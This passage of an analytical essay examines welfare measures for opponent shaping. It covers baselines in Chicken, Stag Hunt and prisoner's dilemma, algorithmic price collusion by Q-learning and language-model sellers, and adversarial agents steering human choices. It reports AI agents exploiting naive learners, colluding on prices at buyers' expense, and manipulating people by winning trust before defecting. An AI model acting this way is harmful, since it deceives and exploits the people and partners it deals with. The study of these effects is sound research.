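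The total stayed at 0, as it must in a zero-sum game. Every outcome of such a game is efficient and has the highest feasible total, so passing either test gives no information about the shaper.

### Chicken: an average that never occurred

The naive baseline for Chicken is 2 each, averaged over ten runs. In every run, one player drove straight and got 3 while the other swerved and got 1, and each player came out ahead in half of the runs. The baseline equals what each player gets if both swerve, although no run ended that way.

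Shaping gave the shaper a payoff of 2.98 and the learner 1.01. Compared with the average baseline, it transferred about 1 from the learner to the shaper. Compared with individual baseline runs, it changed nothing in half the comparisons and transferred about 2 in the other half. An experimenter who had run the baseline only once could have reported either that shaping was harmless or that it reduced the learner's payoff by two thirds.

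The letters used to label the actions also changed the baseline. In a control experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a running tally of past outcomes to check whether the extra information alone would let it dominate. They labeled the other player's actions S and G at first, then N and M, which changed the model's initial tendencies. The table shows the other player's payoff with a naive partner and with a shaper.

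| Letters | Naive partner | Payoff with naive partner | Payoff with shaper | Effect of shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and G | ordinary | 2.00 | 1.01 | −0.99 |
| S and G | with tally | 1.38 | 1.01 | −0.37 |
| N and M | with tally | 3.00 | 1.01 | −1.99 |

The game was the same throughout, and the shaper held the learner to 1.01 with either pair of letters. Yet the estimated harm ranges from 0.37 to 1.99, entirely because the estimates differ in what the learner would otherwise have received. The control shows, as intended, that the tally does not produce shaping by itself. It also shows that a single naive baseline can be a weak basis for estimating harm in a game with two opposed equilibria.

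The shaper passes every test that needs no baseline. The outcome is an equilibrium, it gives the learner its security payoff, and its total is almost the highest available. The learner would not gain by changing its own play against a shaper that always drives straight, because it would crash. The only possible objection is to how the payoffs are divided. If the fallback is each player's security payoff, the learner received less than 1% of the gain.

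In their abstract, Garcia Segura and colleagues group Chicken with the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies as games in which the shaper guides its opponent towards "exploitable equilibria". Strictly speaking, the shaped outcome is an equilibrium only in Chicken. In the other two games, the learner could have greatly increased its payoff by playing differently, so its training is more seriously at fault than in Chicken and the shaper's gain is less secure.

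### Stag Hunt: agreement among the tests

In Stag Hunt, nine of the ten naive pairs ended up hunting hares and one learned to hunt stags, which gives the average payoff of 1.30. With a shaper, both players ended up hunting stags in every run and earned 3.96 each. This is a Pareto improvement that triples the total payoff and divides the gain equally, at 2.66 each. The learner also earns almost 3 more than its security payoff and comes within 0.04 of the highest payoff in the game. The outcome falls short of strict efficiency by that 0.04 because of an occasional wrong move.

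The tests agree because the players' interests nearly coincide. The shaper can get a payoff of 4 only by bringing the learner to 4 as well, so its objective did not need to include the learner's payoff. It had the same objective in the prisoner's dilemma, where it left the learner with a tenth of its former payoff.

This harmony depends on the shaper as well as the game. In the Stag Hunt tournament run by Lee and colleagues, a naive learner paired with M-FOS earned 3.94 and M-FOS earned 3.93. When the learner was paired with Lee and colleagues' own method, which they trained on the prisoner's dilemma, it earned only 2.49 and the shaper earned 3.36. A player can do better than its partner in this game only by hunting a hare while the partner hunts a stag, which lowers the partner's payoff by 4 and its own by 1.

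### Does a bonus count as welfare?

For the modified prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the learner's rewards unchanged. Two naive learners still ended up defecting against each other. When a shaper played a learner, they cooperated in nearly every round, and the shaper earned 5.88 to the learner's 2.86.

The learner gained 1.86 over the naive baseline and came close to the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation. The shaper's 5.88 is harder to interpret because it includes a bonus of 3 for every round of mutual cooperation. The reported payoffs imply mutual cooperation in about 95% of rounds, so the shaper would have received about 3.0 under the original payoffs.

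| | Bonus counted | Bonus left out |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper's payoff | 5.88 | about 3.0 |
| Learner's payoff | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Gain in total over the naive pair | 6.74 | about 3.9 |
| Learner's share of the gain | 28% | about 48% |

The outcome is a Pareto improvement and individually rational whether or not the bonus is counted. Counting it changes only the size of the gain and how the gain is divided. The division is almost equal without the bonus, but with it the learner's share is about what it would get from an extorter with a factor of 2.6.

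Garcia Segura and colleagues suggest that the bonus could represent an intrinsic reward that the shaper receives when the best outcome for everyone occurs. If so, there is a case for counting it as welfare, just as a person's pleasure in a fair deal might count towards theirs. But the researchers added the bonus to change the shaper's behaviour. If it counted as welfare, they could have raised the total without limit by increasing the bonus, even if both players made the same moves. The learner's share of the total would have shrunk towards zero, making its treatment look less fair although its own payoffs had not changed. It seems better to use the altered rewards to explain what the shaper learned and the original payoffs to judge the result.

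A more obvious way to make a shaper benevolent is to reward it with the sum of both players' payoffs. Garcia Segura and colleagues report in a footnote that they considered this and that it moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. Under this reward, cooperating raises the shaper's payoff from 4 to 6 if the learner cooperates, and from 2 to 4 if the learner defects. The shaper therefore cooperates whatever the learner does, which leaves the learner free to defect.

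At that equilibrium the shaper would get 0 in original payoffs and the learner 4. This nearly reverses the payoffs the selfish shaper achieved, with the same total of about 4, and now the shaper, not the learner, is below its security payoff. The utilitarian criterion ranks the two outcomes equally, and both below mutual cooperation, which totals 6. But the footnote describes an equilibrium of the single round. In the repeated game, rewarding the sum need not lead to this outcome, because a shaper that planned across rounds could raise the sum to 6 by withholding cooperation until the learner returned it.

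### Which standards disagree, and in which direction

If a learner gets at least half of a positive joint gain, but no more than all of it, nobody loses, so the outcome is a Pareto improvement. Every Pareto improvement also raises the total. An outcome can therefore pass a looser test and fail a stricter one, but never the reverse. The genetic version of M-FOS produced a Pareto improvement but gave the learner a poor share. Its PPO version, the language-model shaper in the prisoner's dilemma, and M-FOS in Lu and colleagues' Coin Game all raised the total without a Pareto improvement.

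Individual rationality is also looser than the Pareto test whenever the baseline gives both players their security payoffs. When language models played Chicken, the learner kept its security payoff but lost half its average baseline payoff.

Shaping can raise the total payoff but violate individual rationality, or lower the total but satisfy it. In the language models' prisoner's dilemma, the total doubled while the learner fell below its security payoff. With LOLA in Chicken, the total fell while the learner stayed above its security payoff, although both margins were only 0.03. Efficiency also doesn't show how the learner fared. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA's outcome was inefficient but left the learner better off, while the language-model shaper's was almost perfectly efficient but left the learner much worse off.

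Two standards can also rank two methods in opposite orders even when both methods meet them. LOLA and the genetic version of M-FOS each raised the total payoff and benefited the learner, but M-FOS produced the higher total and LOLA produced the higher payoff for the learner.

The language models' Stag Hunt gets the clearest favourable verdict. It passes every comparison with the baseline and misses the ideal outcome by 0.04 per player. The modified prisoner's dilemma comes close if the bonus is left out. LOLA's favourable verdict in the prisoner's dilemma is weaker because it holds against the naive and security baselines but not against mutual cooperation.

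The unfavourable verdict on the language models' matching pennies is the firmest. Every outcome of a zero-sum game passes the tests of total payoff and efficiency, and this one failed every test it could have failed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learners facing the PPO version of M-FOS and the language-model shaper also earned less than each of the naive baseline, their security payoff and the payoff from mutual cooperation. Those two outcomes are favourable only under standards that let the shaper's gain offset the learner's loss, or that consider only whether any payoff was wasted.

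## Whose payoffs count, and over what period

Lu and colleagues included the learning period when averaging payoffs, while Garcia Segura and colleagues left it out. Both groups counted only the two players' payoffs. Changing the period or whose payoffs count can reverse a judgment about whether shaping is cooperative or exploitative.

### An episode that ends badly

Suppose a shaper and a learner cooperate for 80 rounds of the reference prisoner's dilemma, then the shaper defects for 20 rounds while the learner keeps cooperating. This is a simple version of what M-FOS does when it builds cooperation early and exploits it later. Over the 100 rounds, the shaper averages −0.8 and the learner −1.4.

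We could also look only at the last phase, or give later rounds less weight. In a discounted average, round t has weight γ^t, counting from zero:

discounted average = Σ γ^t u_t / Σ γ^t

The table uses γ = 0.96, as in the LOLA experiments. The last column gives the learner's share of the joint gain over mutual defection.

| Accounting | Shaper | Learner | Learner compared with security | Learner's share |
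|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 100 rounds | −0.80 | −1.40 | +0.60 | 33% |
| Discounted average | −0.98 | −1.04 | +0.96 | 48% |
| Last 20 rounds | 0 | −3 | −1.00 | a loss |

With discounting, the shaper looks almost like a tit-for-tat player, because the last 20 rounds have only about 2% of the weight. If those rounds came first, the plain average would stay at −1.4 and the last phase would show mutual cooperation, but the learner's discounted average would fall to −2.14, below its security payoff. Discounting and final-phase accounting therefore lead to opposite verdicts whichever phase comes first.

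Discounting makes sense if the interaction might stop at any moment. A γ of 0.96 could represent a 4% chance of stopping after each round, in which case the pair would reach round 81 less than 4% of the time. Discounting makes less sense if an episode always lasts 100 rounds, because the learner always plays the last 20. The plain average suits that case, as long as what happens to the learner afterwards doesn't matter.

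But a learner may later use the policy it was taught with other partners. In that case, the last of the three phases is the best guide to how it will fare. During the first 80 rounds, a learner that had learned tit-for-tat would play exactly like one that had learned to cooperate unconditionally. Their play differs only once the shaper defects, because a tit-for-tat player would have stopped cooperating after one round.

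The difference affects the learner's payoffs with its next partner. Suppose the learner no longer updates and plays 100 rounds against a player that always defects. If the learner cooperates unconditionally, it gets −3 per round, which lowers its average over both partners to −2.2. If it plays tit-for-tat, it gets −3 in the first round and −2 in each later round.

Even so, the last phase shows only how one partner treated the learner. An experimenter could test the learner's policy by saving copies from before and after the episode, holding them fixed, and pairing both with the same new partners. The difference in their payoffs would measure the shaper's lasting effect on the learner. If the learner will keep updating after the episode, the experimenter should let both copies update too, because a harmful change does less damage when the learner can soon unlearn it.

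### Sellers that cooperate at the buyers' expense

Two competing shops face something like a prisoner's dilemma. Each can gain by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. In *algorithmic collusion*, pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. Each algorithm responds to price cuts in a way that teaches the other not to make them. Both shops gain, but the buyers, who are not players in the game, pay higher prices.

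Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied this with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. Each seller's algorithm chose among 15 prices and stored both sellers' prices from the previous period. For each pair of previous prices, it kept a running estimate of the discounted profit from charging each price. At first it chose prices at random, then increasingly chose the one with the highest estimate. The algorithms were not instructed to collude and could not communicate.

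Calvano and colleagues measured the result with a profit-gain index:

Δ = (average profit per firm − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The Nash profit is what each firm earns in the equilibrium of a single period, and the monopoly profit is what each earns if they set prices to maximise their joint profit. The index is 0% when firms earn the Nash profit and 100% when they earn the monopoly profit. With two sellers, it was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

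To see what kept prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in the next period, and prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the price cut lowered the discounted profit of the algorithm that made it. Each algorithm treated its rival's prices as part of the environment, so neither was a shaper, but each one's punishments affected the other much as tit-for-tat affects a naive learner.

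The index is a baseline comparison on a standard scale, so it doesn't depend on the currency. In the reference prisoner's dilemma, with mutual cooperation in place of monopoly, the index equals the players' average payoff plus 2. Extortion with a factor of 3 scores 86%, about the same as the two sellers. Because the index averages over the players, it can't distinguish an even division from an extortionate one.

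Its zero point is also slightly uncertain because the 15 available prices did not include the exact Nash price. Sellers at the nearest price above it would have scored about 12%.

The algorithms discounted future profit by 5% per period, but the index counts only profit after their behaviour had settled, which took 850,000 periods on average in one typical setting. Discounted back to the first period, that profit is worth practically nothing. The index describes sellers that deploy already trained algorithms well, but it is a poor measure of what sellers would earn if the algorithms learned while in use. Prices did, however, start to rise long before behaviour settled.

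None of these figures includes the buyers. We can add them using the four-seller version of the same market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), where the equilibrium price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. By the standard consumer surplus formula for this kind of demand, this price increase costs buyers 0.66 per period, while the four sellers together gain 0.48. The change is a Pareto improvement if we count only the sellers, but it fails even the utilitarian test once we include buyers, because the total falls by 0.18.

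### How a regulator would judge tit-for-tat

Hartline divides the later experiments into two groups. In one, algorithms learn strategies such as tit-for-tat or avoiding price wars, as Calvano and colleagues' algorithms did. In the other, prices stay high because of a statistical mistake. An algorithm with no memory of past prices may treat each price as having a fixed distribution of profits, when those profits depend on what a rival is learning at the same time.

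Legal theories of collusion focus on explicit agreements, so Hartline proposes to define competitive behaviour instead. A seller is competitive if its swap regret per round shrinks towards zero, which it can achieve whatever its rivals do. A regulator could check this from market data without seeing the seller's code. With enough data, the test passes sellers whose regret is below a chosen limit and fails those whose regret is more than twice that limit. Halving the limit roughly quadruples the rounds needed. The test can miss collusion if the regulator doesn't know the sellers' costs, because a collusive price may look like the competitive price of a seller with higher costs.

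A tit-for-tat player that keeps its price high fails this test because in every round it passes up the profit it could make by undercutting. The regulator wants to detect this kind of reciprocity between sellers, even though it looked fair between two players.

Hartline also considers a seller that commits to a high price. Its rivals respond with medium-high prices, and every seller is better off. An outside observer can't tell this leader from a seller that set a high price out of ignorance, but Hartline's definition classes both as uncompetitive and the followers as competitive, because the followers are best-responding. The weaker requirement of low regret against single actions would protect buyers less, because a leader could manipulate sellers that meet it into outcomes that are worse for buyers.

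### Language models that set prices

Newer experiments replace Q-learning with language models, which can reach high prices within a few dozen periods. Lee ran four-seller markets for 200 periods, using the cheapest model from each of four providers and instructing the models to maximise long-run profit. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit-gain index was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers gained nothing because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and they lost too many customers. A low index therefore does not show that buyers were better off.

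When Lee mixed the models, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini opened and settled at the highest price, but it earned the least of the three models that colluded because its rivals priced a few cents below it. Someone who judged the sellers by relative earnings might take Gemini for the victim, even though it did the most to raise the price buyers paid.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds, however, that high prices are harder to sustain when sellers differ in patience, because the less patient seller has more to gain from undercutting. Lee also cites evidence from Germany, where margins in local markets with two petrol stations rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not after only one had.

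*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Models that saw the raw price history and set a new price every period could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Models that worked from summaries and chose a probability distribution over prices every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices. Against slower learning algorithms, the second type profited by undercutting. The slower seller lost sales, but buyers paid less than that seller was charging, so part of the seller's loss went to the buyers, who are outside the game.

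### More than one shaper in a group

Adding players raises a similar question, since a shaper may help some of them and harm others. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended SHAPER to groups of three to five players. Each shaping episode had 1,000 stretches of 100 rounds. The shapers trained on their total reward over the episode, but the reported welfare figures describe play after training converged.

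In the group prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives every other player 2. Total welfare was highest when about a third of the group were shapers and fell when shapers became the majority. Souly and colleagues attribute the fall to shapers exploiting the few remaining naive learners too heavily.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a group of three ends in mutual defection if it has no shapers, and that otherwise every shaper defects and every naive learner cooperates. The table gives gains over mutual defection.

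| Group of three | Each shaper | Each naive learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shapers, all defect | – | 0 | 0 |
| One shaper | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Two shapers | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Everyone cooperates | – | 3 | 9 |

With one shaper, the two learners still gain, because each receives 2 from the other's cooperation. If a second shaper replaces one of the learners, the remaining learner loses that 2 and falls below its security payoff. The first shaper behaves the same way in both cases, so whether a learner gains or loses depends on who else is in the group.

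This calculation always puts the peak at a single shaper, or a fifth of a group of five. Souly and colleagues' peak of about a third may be higher because one shaper has trouble steering many learners. They found that a lone shaper improved total welfare less as groups grew, and in some of the larger games it did no better than naive learning.

The pattern also depends on the game. In Snowdrift, the group needs only one player to clear the road, and those who shovel split a fixed amount of work. Having more shapers raised total welfare because they coordinated better on which naive learner to leave with the work. Total welfare doesn't measure this unfairness. In Stag Hunt and a tragedy-of-the-commons game, which reward cooperation only when enough players join in, having more shapers did not raise welfare.

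In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) used Advantage Alignment in a simulation with five companies and three investors. Companies could spend part of their capital on reducing climate risk, which benefited every company. The shaping agents ended with more total wealth than agents trained by ordinary methods and spent less on reducing the risk.

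Total wealth here means the companies' capital plus the investors' cash. It includes climate damage to the companies, but not to anyone else. Duque and colleagues report the probability of a damaging climate event separately. This is sensible because a policy that makes the eight players richer could still put other people in more danger.

### Equal earnings in a trust game

Another problem with human learners is that experiments record what people are paid, which may not be all they care about. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained artificial agents to steer people's choices. One of their experiments was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenters triple that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return.

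People played the investor, and the artificial agent, which Dezfouli and colleagues call an adversary, played the trustee. The trustee could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. The researchers first recorded 232 people playing with a trustee that repaid at random, and trained a neural network to predict their choices. They then trained two adversaries using this network in place of human investors.

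Both adversaries learned by the same method but with different rewards. MAX's reward was its own earnings. FAIR lost reward in proportion to the absolute difference between the two sides' total earnings at the end of the game. After this training, 209 people played with MAX and 155 with FAIR.

MAX earned significantly more than either the random trustee or FAIR, and FAIR produced a significantly smaller earnings gap than either the random trustee or MAX (p < 0.001 for both results). MAX repaid investors generously at first to win their trust, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. FAIR repaid more overall, and people invested more with it as the game went on.

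The experiment shows that the same shaping method can produce a different division of earnings when its reward changes. The size of the gap is much weaker evidence about exploitation. An investor who sends nothing keeps 20 units per round, which is the security payoff. The next table compares some possible rounds with that payoff.

| Sent | Returned | Investor earns | Trustee earns | Gap | Investor's gain |
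|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | +10 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | +20 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | −20 |

A payoff gap of 20 can arise when the players don't deal with each other, when the trustee keeps the whole gain, or when they split the gain equally. An equal split always leaves the investor 20 ahead, because the investor starts with 20 and the trustee with nothing. The absolute gap also doesn't show which player is ahead.

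A gap of zero isn't conclusive either. When people invested about 10 of their initial 20 units, FAIR typically returned around 30% of the tripled amount, which left each side with about 20. The investor had gained nothing, and the trustee had received the entire surplus. By the share-of-gain measure, this is worse for the learner than any extortion with a finite factor. Equal earnings might still be the right aim if the initial 20 units were a windfall to which neither side had a special claim. For anyone who thinks the investor owned them, the gain is the better measure.

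The significance tests compare the adversary's earnings and the size of the gap between conditions. Finding out whether MAX harmed its investors would require comparing their totals with the 200 units they could have kept, or with what they earned from the random trustee.

### When the reward is part of the steering

In another experiment, the adversary controlled the rewards. On each of 100 trials, people chose between two squares, and a smiley face worth one cent appeared if their choice had earned a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could choose when. It placed rewards on its target square when people were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards on trials when people were unlikely to choose that square. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards.

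Someone who always chose the target would have earned 25 cents, the same as someone who always chose the other square, so we can't tell from the payment whether favouring one square is bad for a person. If the squares stood for two products of different quality, the harm would come from that difference, which the recorded reward doesn't include.

In the third experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues paid participants a flat $0.40, regardless of performance. Participants had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. By choosing when the rare shapes appeared, the adversary raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7. Measured by payment, the adversary had no effect on participants' welfare, but it made them worse off if welfare depends on how well they did what they were trying to do.
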